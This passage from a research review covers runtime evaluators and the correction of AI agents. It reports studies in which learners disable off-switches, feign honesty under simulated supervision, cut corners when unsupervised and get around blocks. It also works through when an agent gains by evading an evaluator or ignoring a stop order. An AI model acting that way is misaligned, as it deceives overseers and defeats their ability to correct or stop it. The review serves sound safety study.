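Designers can also use a language model earlier in the process. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a model can translate a policy document into formal rules, and the software then turns each rule back into ordinary language for a person to review. The model may still misunderstand the policy, but the reviewer has a chance to notice before the rule takes effect, and the finished rule gives the same verdict every time. Ferrando favours a similar division, in which language models help to draft rules and predict events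 while a formal monitor enforces the rules.

An evaluator can combine several checks and block an action if any of them flags it. Ferrando tested this with one monitor that tracked approvals and the order of actions and another that inspected the text and destination of reports. In a small set of constructed cases with six unsafe requests, each monitor alone let two through, and together they stopped all six. The second monitor was a simple program, but a language model could fill the same role. The combination would keep the guarantee for everything the formal rules cover, but it would also accumulate false alarms from each check.

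### Bounding the probability of harm

When a language model judges that an action is probably fine, designers may still want to know how bad things could be if that judgement is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem of uncertainty about how the world works. It considers a set of theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Each theory gives an estimate of the risk, and averaging them may give a figure that is far too low if the correct theory is in a small minority. The highest estimate can never be too low, but relying on it would forbid almost everything if the set included every eccentric theory. The paper therefore proposes using the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

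The evaluator first gives each hypothesis a prior weight, which expresses how plausible the hypothesis is before any data come in. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute posterior weights, raising the weight of hypotheses that predicted the observations well and lowering the weight of those that predicted them badly. Each hypothesis also implies a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

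To find the plausible set, the evaluator ranks the hypotheses from the heaviest to the lightest. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all hypotheses down to and including that one. Let p be the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and ε the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α < εp, then with probability at least 1 − ε the following holds at every step and for every action:

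P(harm if the true hypothesis holds) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any hypothesis in the plausible set

The bound requires p to be greater than zero, so the true hypothesis must be among those the evaluator considers. If it is missing, its prior weight is zero, no α is small enough, and the result provides no guarantee.

Suppose the evaluator is considering three hypotheses about an action and will allow the action only if the risk is at most 0.03.

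| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, 0.0169, so an evaluator that uses the average allows the action. A simplified version of the cautious rule uses the highest risk estimate among the hypotheses with a weight above 0.05. Only A and B qualify, and the higher of their estimates is 0.05, so the evaluator blocks the action. The exact rule with α = 0.05 keeps the same two hypotheses, because C's weight of 0.02 is less than 0.05 times the total weight of 1.

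If all three hypotheses have a prior weight of one third, α = 0.05 satisfies the condition only if ε is greater than 0.15, so the bound of 0.05 comes with just under 85% confidence. For 95% confidence, α has to be below about 0.0167. Hypothesis C then enters the plausible set, and the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.6. With a million hypotheses of equal prior weight, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00000005, and the set could include many improbable theories under which almost any action looks dangerous.

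Bengio and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. When α was close to zero, the evaluator rejected nearly every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the cautious rule performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game involved only about a thousand hypotheses, so a computer could calculate the weights exactly. For a realistic agent, a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

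The threshold also applies to one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 3% risk of harm, has a 53% chance of causing harm at least once. Designers who want to limit the risk over a whole job therefore need a much lower threshold for each action, which makes the evaluator block more actions.

### What a standard must contain to protect correction

None of these methods protects human correction by default. If the manager approved the mailing at the start, the 101st email satisfies a rule that requires approval. A language model instructed to check for data leaks may also classify the email as harmless, and the email may carry almost no risk of the harm that a probability bound covers. An evaluator will reliably block the email only if the standard can represent the stop order, the people who may give one, and attempts to interfere with the order.

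In formal rules, a stop order can be an event with a sender and a task attached. A suitable rule might be that after an authorised person stops a task, the gate allows no further action on it, except listed steps for winding it down, until an authorised person restarts it. The gate can check this rule at every action. It can't check "after a stop order, the agent eventually shuts down" this way, because an agent that has delayed for an hour may still comply later. Xiao and colleagues check such open-ended duties when the session ends, which is too late if the duty is to end the session. A deadline solves this problem. ProbGuard's traffic rules, for example, start a countdown when a light changes and record a violation if the car has not responded before the countdown ends. Even with a deadline, a gate can only withhold actions, so another mechanism has to switch the agent off.

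The stop rule also needs priority over the rest of the standard. Suppose another rule requires that every client eventually hear about the new supplier. Xiao and colleagues' software checks for conflicts by testing whether any possible history satisfies all the rules. The test would find no conflict, because the manager could give the stop order after the last email. But if she stops the mailing after 100 emails, 100 clients have still not been notified. The software reminds the agent of any unfulfilled duty at the end of a session, so it would prompt the agent to send the emails that the manager had stopped.

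The evaluator must also establish who gave an order. Ferrando points out that a model saying an action is approved is not evidence that it is, and the same applies when an agent claims that the manager has lifted a stop. Stop and restart orders should reach the evaluator through a channel that the agent can't write to. The content of ordinary records is a poor substitute for such a channel. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check on where payment and contact details came from, and a single planted line defeated it in at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

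Interference is harder to write into rules, because an agent could disable the manager's account, start a helper that keeps running, or send her a misleading progress report. A shield could prevent some of this if its model includes the stop channel and its designers count losing that channel as an unsafe state. It would then forbid earlier steps that could make the loss unavoidable, just as it keeps the valve shut above 93 litres, but it would not forbid a route that the model leaves out.

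A language model has an advantage here because it may classify a misleading report as interference without a rule about reports. Its written instructions still have to state whose orders count, that a stop takes precedence over finishing the task, and which winding-down steps remain allowed. Other software has to verify who sent each order and pass the result to the model. Otherwise, the model can use only a message's wording to judge whether the manager has changed her mind.

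For a probability bound, the designers have to define harm to include the failure of an authorised correction to take effect. The evaluator also needs data about such failures, which raises a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues discuss for harm in general. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If an agent then falsifies the records, the new data favour the wrong hypothesis. The same could happen with a log showing that the assistant stopped. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing an α low enough to keep both hypotheses in the plausible set. If the true hypothesis counts tampering as harmful, the evaluator can then try to block the first attempt at tampering.

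An evaluator's caution about harm can prevent correction. Suppose it applies its harm test to the manager's order to stop, and gives a weight of 0.08 to the hypothesis that an impostor sent the order. Under that hypothesis, obeying would carry a 5% risk of harm. With the same α and threshold as in the worked example, the evaluator will refuse the order. Designers could exempt stop orders from the harm test and keep strict identity checks for orders that restart a task or change the standard. This works well for a mailing, where a false stop causes little more than a delay. If the agent controls heavy machinery, the exemption should cover only a safe shutdown procedure that the designers worked out in advance.

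## How blocked actions change what an agent learns

A runtime evaluator does not change the proposing agent's parameters, but developers may later train the agent on runs in which the evaluator intervened. The agent could learn to propose fewer harmful actions or to avoid the evaluator, or it could learn nothing from the interventions. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, where the outcome depends on how the learning algorithm handles an action that the agent did not choose.

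Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a long route for a reward of 7. The short route has a checkpoint where the evaluator stops the robot half the time, leaving it with no reward. The long route has no checkpoint. A learner that ignores overrides will value the short route at 10 and keep taking it, although it receives only 5 on average. A learner that counts the reward it actually receives will value the short route at 5, so it will take the long route and bypass the checkpoint.

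The detour may be good or bad. If the evaluator stops the robot because the short route crosses a playground, the designers wanted it to take the long route. If the long route is open only because the designers haven't put a checkpoint on it, the robot has learned to avoid oversight. The robot can't learn the difference from its rewards, because they are the same in both cases.

Now suppose the robot can disable the checkpoint, but doing so reduces its reward by 2. A learner that counts realised reward disables the checkpoint because it values this plan at 8 and the long route at 7. A learner that ignores overrides also values the plan at 8, but it expects 10 if it leaves the checkpoint in place, so it does. It has no reason to resist the evaluator, but only because its estimates ignore the possibility of being stopped. Treating a block as evidence of what people want could give an agent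 a better reason to accept it, but neither learner does this.

### The modified-action model

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) provides a general model of this situation. It builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy π gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

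Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one element, an action selection function:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π

In an ordinary Markov decision process, P_A equals π(a | s), because the agent's choice always takes effect. If the delivery robot always tries to proceed at the checkpoint, P_A assigns probability one half to proceeding and one half to stopping. P_A depends on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests what the agent would do in other states, or inspects its neural network, before letting it act.

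Several common training objectives lead to equally good policies when nothing modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that these objectives can lead to different policies when something does. Three of the algorithms they analyse keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The three algorithms differ in how they calculate that value.

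| Algorithm | How it values the next state | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action available there | The best policy for a world without overrides |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action drawn from the agent's own policy | The best policy for a world without overrides |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action that actually takes effect | A policy that allows for future overrides but ignores any override of the present action |
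| Evolution strategies | It doesn't, and compares the total reward of whole policies | The best policy it can find for the world with overrides |

At the checkpoint, proceeding is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning passes the higher value, 10, back to the short route. Empirical Sarsa passes back the average outcome, 5. Evolution strategies try both routes many times and find that the long one yields more reward.

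Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner may come to work against overrides. It may steer towards situations where overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off-switch. It may also choose its present action, or its whole policy, to avoid triggering an override. Maximising total reward can encourage both, while Empirical Sarsa's objective encourages only the first. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa encourage neither. Langlois and Everitt cite evidence of the danger from an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

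The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa require every action to take effect in every state infinitely often. An evaluator that always blocks an action violates this condition, so the proofs don't guarantee that the learner will ignore the blocking. If the checkpoint stopped the robot every time, the robot would never observe the reward for proceeding, and Q-learning's estimate for that action would stay at its starting value. The robot would take the long route if that value was low and stay on the short route if it was high. Empirical Sarsa's proof has a further condition, because in some environments its equations have no solution.

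### Safe interruptibility

The modified-action model generalises earlier work in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). The paper's example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it receives no reward for the trip. The designers consider the outside work more important, but the interruptions give the robot a greater incentive to stay inside.

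Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. While interrupted, the agent follows a separate policy, such as stepping back from a cliff. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it still learns in the long run to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such a learner should learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

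Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, provided that it keeps exploring and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Ordinary Sarsa is not, because it learns from the actions it takes, including those imposed by interruptions. It becomes safely interruptible if its updates use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed action. Langlois and Everitt's Virtual Sarsa makes the same change.

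If an interruption always succeeds, the agent can't explore past it and may never learn what would have happened without it, so some interruptions have to fail during training. Orseau and Armstrong let these failures become rarer over time. In one schedule their proof covers, the chance that an interruption fails after t steps is 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Multiplying the schedule by a positive constant below 1 lowers the figure but never to zero. That failure rate would do little harm in a simulator but would be unacceptable for an emergency stop on a real robot.

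Orseau and Armstrong also show that an ideal agent, one that no computer could run, can be safely interruptible while learning to act well in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown would cost it reward. The result shows that great learning ability does not by itself produce resistance, but it does not establish how to build such an agent or whether ordinary training would produce one.

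MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility. Their work addresses two of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out, since the agent learns neither to block the shutdown button nor to press it. But the agent has no reason of its own to shut down, so the imposed policy has to make it stop. Because the agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it, it also won't prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem for scheduled shutdowns, where people would want the agent to leave its work in good order, and suggest that these may need a completely different solution.

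Interruptions can also affect other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers groups in which people can interrupt each agent separately, and notes that these interruptions may change the joint policy the group learns.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the learner. When someone presses the interruption button, the agent continues in a virtual world as if it were still earning reward, while the operator controls the real machine. The interruption therefore causes no loss of reward for the agent to learn from, but the method works only if the agent doesn't notice the switch.

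### What the learners did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which a supervisor judges an agent by simulating it. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, then either completes it honestly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Honest work gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs it in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

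| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward in the chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy needed far more training data than the others, but it found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the supervisor's simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Although nothing in the algorithm specifies deception, it learned to look honest in the simulation because it kept whatever raised the total reward.

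Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa received the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that the reward is flawed. This only helps if someone looks at the blocked attempts. If the supervisor's check failed or the developers removed it, both agents would succeed in exploiting the flaw.

Ignoring overrides can also be a fault. Langlois and Everitt tested agents in two gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells, adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off-switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random actions then replace most of its choices and make the goal harder to reach. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank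 the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off-switch.

Designers can get both cases right if they decide which interventions the learner should take into account. If the learning algorithm records the action the agent chose after drinking, rather than the random one that replaced it, the randomness looks like a feature of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. For the off-switch, the algorithm should record the action that took effect.

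Leike and colleagues found that this detail matters in practice. They trained two neural-network learners, A2C and Rainbow, on their own version of the off-switch test. The path to the goal crosses a cell that stops the agent half the time, and a button on a longer path disables the interruption. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, avoided the button only after the researchers changed their code so that Rainbow learned from the action that took effect instead of the one it had proposed.

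Langlois and Everitt show that, contrary to expectation, the standard division between off-policy and on-policy algorithms does not predict which ones ignore overrides. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while following another, whereas on-policy algorithms, such as Sarsa, learn about the policy they follow. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy because it samples its next action from its current policy, but it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

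### When the supervisor is absent

An evaluator can also affect learning through penalties, and ignoring overrides during learning does not prevent this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an absent-supervisor test in which a yellow cell offers a shortcut to the goal. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the yellow cell if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time.

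Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Rainbow had ignored interruptions in the off-switch test, but here the supervisor's presence changes the reward, which every reinforcement learner uses. If the checkpoint always let the delivery robot through but deducted 4 points each time, even a Q-learning robot would value the short route at 6 and take the unchecked long route, which is worth 7.

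Leike and colleagues suggest inspecting the agent at random, so that it always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. This works only if the agent cannot tell when an inspection is taking place. Another approach is to give no training signal when the supervisor is away. *Parenting* (2019), which trains agents on human feedback, did this in a version of the same test. Its agents received 50 rounds of feedback with the supervisor present and were then tested with the supervisor absent. In 96 of 100 trials the agent kept to the best supervised path, and in the other four it ran into a wall. The agents had never taken a shortcut unsupervised and gone unpunished, so they had not learned that the supervisor's absence made a difference.

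### Language-model agents adapt within a task

Most language-model agents do not learn in this way while they work, because their parameters stay fixed. Orseau and Armstrong note that interrupting a learner that has already found the best policy does not bias it. The same reasoning applies to a language model that has finished training. But a refusal can still change the agent's next action, because it enters the history that the model reads before choosing.

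Many evaluators are designed to help an agent correct a blocked action. In *OSGuard* (2026), an evaluator for agents that operate a computer briefly explains each block, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state, up to a fixed number of retries. *MENTOR* (2026) sends the agent the passage of the manual that its call violated and suggests a different call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lets the model correct a denied call using the evaluator's feedback, or has other software repair the call and prove that the result is permitted. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

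Not every model adapts well. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small language models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. One remedy it tests prevents the model from producing the exact text of a failed call. Two calls count as the same even if their arguments come in a different order, because otherwise a model that only reordered the arguments would make the ban look more effective than it is. An evaluator that blocks particular commands has a similar weakness, since the agent may find another command with the same effect.

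A revised action may respect the reason for a block or merely get past it. After the evaluator blocks an email, the office assistant might ask the manager what she wants, or it might put the announcement in a calendar invitation. Limiting retries helps prevent such workarounds. If the evaluator misses 2% of harmful variants and attempts are independent, an agent has about a 6% chance of getting one through in three attempts and about a 33% chance in twenty. An agent that learns from the evaluator's explanation of each block could succeed more often.

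### Later training on logged runs

Blocks can affect the agent's parameters, even without an explicit penalty, if developers use the logged runs to train its next version. Suppose the delivery robot's controller is a language model that initially takes each route half the time, and the developers train it only on runs in which it completed the delivery. Out of 200 runs, all 100 on the long route qualify, but only 50 of the 100 on the short route do. If the new model copies these proportions, it takes the long route 67% of the time. Two more rounds of training raise this to 80% and then 89%.

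The developers may have meant only to remove failed runs, but they have trained the model to avoid the checkpoint. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. The choice of score matters even more for the office assistant. If developers rank runs by how many clients received the announcement, the runs in which the agent got around the manager's stop order will rank highest.

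What an agent learns also depends on how the log records blocked actions. A language-model agent's transcript usually records the blocked call as the agent's own output and the refusal as a reply, so training on it treats the evaluator as part of the environment. Trained on records of this form, Rainbow would have learned to take interruptions into account, which is why Leike and colleagues changed their code.

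Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search algorithms, which include these methods, can easily be made safely interruptible, and A2C, which learned to disable its off-switch, is a policy-gradient method. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest such method, in a game with three options that gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to give the agent whichever options it had assigned a low probability. The evolution strategy learned to select mostly the worst option and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning kept selecting the best and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its selections almost evenly between the best and middle options and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt say that REINFORCE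 behaves differently from the other algorithms they studied, and leave a precise account to future work.

Developers could try to copy Q-learning by scoring each blocked run as if the evaluator had allowed it, perhaps by letting the run continue in a simulator. The agent would then have less reason to avoid the evaluator, but training would also reward it for proposing harmful actions. If developers instead reward the agent for avoiding blocks, it may learn either to behave better or to escape notice, as Shah and colleagues warn. To find out which it has learned, developers need evidence that does not come from the evaluator, such as a person's review of actions the evaluator allowed.

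### Pressure for fewer vetoes

Developers also choose among agents and evaluators, and they have good reasons to prefer combinations that interrupt them less. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, many developers using Claude Code found approving each action so disruptive that they turned off all permission checks. Anthropic calls this unsafe in most situations and built auto mode partly as an alternative. In *DreamGuard* (2026), the evaluator's main objective is to stop unsafe actions in time while raising few false alerts on safe runs.

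Reducing false alarms is sensible, but the total number of vetoes is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two versions of an agent each propose 20 harmful actions in a month. The evaluator catches 18 from the first version but only 5 from the second, which tends to split harmful actions into innocent-looking steps. A developer who chooses the version with fewer vetoes gets 15 harmful actions a month instead of 2.

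This kind of selection resembles an evolution strategy carried out by hand, because the developer compares the overall results of several versions and keeps the best without looking at how each one learned. Even if every version came from an algorithm that ignores overrides, this choice could still favour versions that avoid the evaluator. Herd observes that an agent without further reinforcement learning is under no direct pressure to deceive its reviewers, but this observation does not cover the indirect pressure from selection. That pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from training, because a developer compares a handful of versions and an evolution strategy may compare many thousands.

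### Turner's argument against approval as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that developers should not try to build an agent that wants the evaluator's approval, even though it might seem safer than one that merely tolerates being blocked. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's goal is to get the highest score. If training succeeds, the actor aims for a high score rather than for whatever the score was supposed to measure, so it looks for plans that the grader overrates.

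Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains from finding ways to fool her. The first child can also be mistaken about what counts as hard work, but he isn't trying to find such mistakes.

The danger grows with the number of plans the actor can consider. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, but the grader mistakenly scores it higher than any honest plan. An actor that examines ten plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. An actor that examines 100,000 will almost certainly find at least one and choose it. Turner doubts that more graders or a smarter grader would solve the problem, because the actor would still be searching for their mistakes.

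Turner's argument concerns agents whose goal is a high score, and does not rule out using scores as rewards during training. An agent rewarded for approval during training may come to care about something else. Langlois and Everitt's results support part of this distinction, since several of their algorithms trained on reward but learned policies that did not maximise it. Turner also thinks the problem is manageable when the agent can choose only from a small set of actions. He accepts that nobody can fool a grader that approves just one exact plan, but such a grader does not help when people want the agent to find a plan they could not have specified themselves.

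One critic replied that the comparison is unfair because it assumes an imperfect grader but a child who has learned exactly the right values. A perfect grader would leave the actor nothing to exploit, and an agent with slightly wrong values could be as dangerous as one that fools its grader. Developers also have to judge the agent's behaviour accurately during training, or they will reinforce the wrong values. On this view, giving an agent its own values does not remove the need for accurate evaluation.

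A defender of Turner's position answered that approval-seeking requires both an agent that pursues the grade and a grader that withstands every plan the agent can devise. An agent that cares about the task itself needs only the right goal, and can then use its own abilities to avoid being fooled. The defender thought this advantage more likely than not, but conceded that it is not obvious. The advantage would shrink if training an agent to have the right goal needs a grader almost as good as the one that approval-seeking requires.

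The disagreement matters less for an evaluator that only allows or blocks, because an agent with its own task gains nothing from a higher score once its action has passed. The agent still has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes if the best plan for its task is one the evaluator should block. Both sides of the debate thought it would help to know why an agent had chosen a plan, since the reason could turn out to be the plan's effect on the grader. The messages and commands that Claude Code's classifier reads may not be enough to show the agent's reason.

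## When an agent has reason to defer to an evaluator

An agent may have a reason to accept an evaluator's block even if nobody forces it to or penalises it for refusing. If it wants what people want but is unsure what that is, a verdict from someone who knows more is useful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple game to show when such an agent does better by letting a person decide.

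### The off-switch game

The game involves one agent, one person and one decision. The agent is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the agent has only a probability for each value U might take. The agent's goal is to do well by the person, so it has three options to compare:

- It can act at once without consulting her, which is worth U.
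- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Let E[·] stand for the average according to the agent's beliefs. Acting at once is worth E[U] to the agent. A rational person allows the action only if U is not negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, the same holds for the averages:

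E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the office assistant thinks an email has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the manager and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Sending it at once has an expected value of 2. Asking her first has an expected value of 6, because she will stop the email if it is harmful. If the assistant were 99% sure that the email was good, sending it would be worth 9.8 and asking 9.9, so asking would add only 0.1.

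This result is stronger than utility indifference, which at best makes an agent not care whether someone switches it off. But the result holds only if the person's choice carries information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the agent some fraction of E[U], which is never more than it could get by either acting or switching itself off, whichever is better. So an agent has no reason to keep an evaluator that it regards as a source of random failures.

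People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off-switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′(U) the rate at which that probability rises with U. The advantage of waiting over the agent's next best option is then

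σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

where a correction is any decision by the person that differs from what the agent would have done alone. The second term is what corrections would cost if they came at random. The first is large when the agent is very uncertain and the person's decisions follow U closely. A confident agent has a small σ², so even a fairly competent person may not be worth consulting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

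Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. An agent that is less sure than its evidence warrants will leave its off-switch enabled, but it will be worse at choosing useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. The game also assumes that the person is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

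### An imperfect evaluator in place of the person

The same reasoning applies if a runtime evaluator takes the person's place, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. An action is worth +1 to people with probability p and −c otherwise. The evaluator approves good actions with probability a and bad ones with probability b, and a blocked action is worth 0. Acting unchecked is worth p − (1 − p)c, and deferring to the evaluator is worth pa − (1 − p)cb. Deferring is therefore better than acting unchecked when

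(1 − p)c(1 − b) > p(1 − a)

The left side is the harm the agent expects the evaluator to prevent, and the right side is the value of the good actions it expects the evaluator to block by mistake. Suppose a bad action does five times as much harm as a good one does good (c = 5), and the evaluator approves 95% of good actions and 20% of bad ones.

| Agent's confidence p | Value of acting unchecked | Value of deferring | Best option |
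|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.025 | Switch off |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.755 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.9305 | Act unchecked |

At p = 0.9, the evaluator prevents 0.4 of expected harm and wrongly blocks 0.045 of expected benefit, so the agent does better by deferring. At p = 0.99, it prevents only 0.04 of harm and blocks 0.0495 of benefit, so the agent does slightly better by acting alone. Deferring is the best option for any p between about 0.513 and 0.988.

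The evaluator is equally good in every row, and only the agent's confidence changes. This makes overconfidence particularly dangerous, because the agent sees no reason to defer when it needs the check. Suppose the agent puts p at 0.99 when only 90% of such actions are good. It will act unchecked and average 0.4 per action, although deferring would have averaged 0.755.

False alarms are usually seen as a problem for users, but they also weaken a confident, cooperative agent's reason to defer. If the evaluator wrongly blocked 4% of good actions instead of 5%, the agent with p = 0.99 would slightly prefer to defer. At p = 0.999, the agent would prefer to defer only if that rate fell below about 0.4%.

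In most systems with a runtime evaluator, the agent is not supposed to be able to act unchecked. The calculation then shows whether the agent has reason to look for a way around the evaluator. At p = 0.99, avoiding one check gains it 0.0095, which hardly justifies any effort. Disabling the evaluator for the next 1,000 actions would gain it 9.5, so by its own estimate the agent could give up the value of nine good actions to disable it and still come out ahead.

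All of this assumes that the agent cares about the value of its actions to people. If the office assistant's only goal is to send as many emails as possible, it can be sure the next email serves that goal. A verdict that the email would upset the client is irrelevant to the goal, so even a perfect evaluator gives the assistant no reason to hold back.

### Obedience and doing well

A cooperative agent may learn so much about what people want that it has little reason to follow their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step but chooses its own action. The person giving the orders knows how much each feature of an outcome matters to her, and the robot has to infer this from her orders. The paper compares this robot with one that follows every order.

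If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average as obeying her blindly, and better if she sometimes mistakenly gives orders that don't serve those preferences. As the robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones available. Its advantage over blind obedience is eventually larger if she makes many mistakes, though the robot then takes longer to learn from her.

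A robot that follows only the orders it judges best is not corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense. Once it has learned all it can about people's preferences, another order to stop gives it no new evidence. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. It does little harm if the robot has learned the right preferences, but if the robot has become certain of the wrong ones, no order will correct it. An assistant that is sure the manager wants the mailing finished could dismiss her stop order as a mistake. Ryan Carey has constructed cases in which a programmer's error produces this false confidence.

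Milli and colleagues show how a gap in the robot's model can have this effect. Suppose the office assistant assumes that the value of a mailing is proportional to the number of clients who hear the news. The manager orders it to email exactly 100 of the 200 clients. Under the assistant's model, this order can't be best, because if each notice does good, all 200 clients should get one, and if each does harm, none should. The assistant will ignore the order, even though the manager may know that the other 100 clients' contracts are still under negotiation.

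In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than the blindly obedient robot. This suggests that it is better for an agent's model to include too many features than too few.

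Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it infers the person's preferences. A simple method, maximum likelihood estimation, picks the preferences that make the person's orders so far most probable. With a suitable limit on the size of the estimates, a robot using this method will follow the first order it receives if any preferences in its model would make that order best. The theoretically optimal robot may not, because its prior beliefs can outweigh the order. Misjudging how error-prone the person is can also change the optimal robot's actions, but it doesn't change those of a robot using maximum likelihood.

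Milli and colleagues use this property to detect a faulty model. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something important, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the unmodified one when features were missing and equally well when they were not. A runtime evaluator could use a similar test. If an agent often can't find a sensible reason for a block, its model of people's intentions may be wrong.

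Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make robots err on the side of obedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues also argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe. They add that machines can be wrong too, so in some cases their operators should not accept a refusal.

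### Repeated decisions, mistaken people and costly questions

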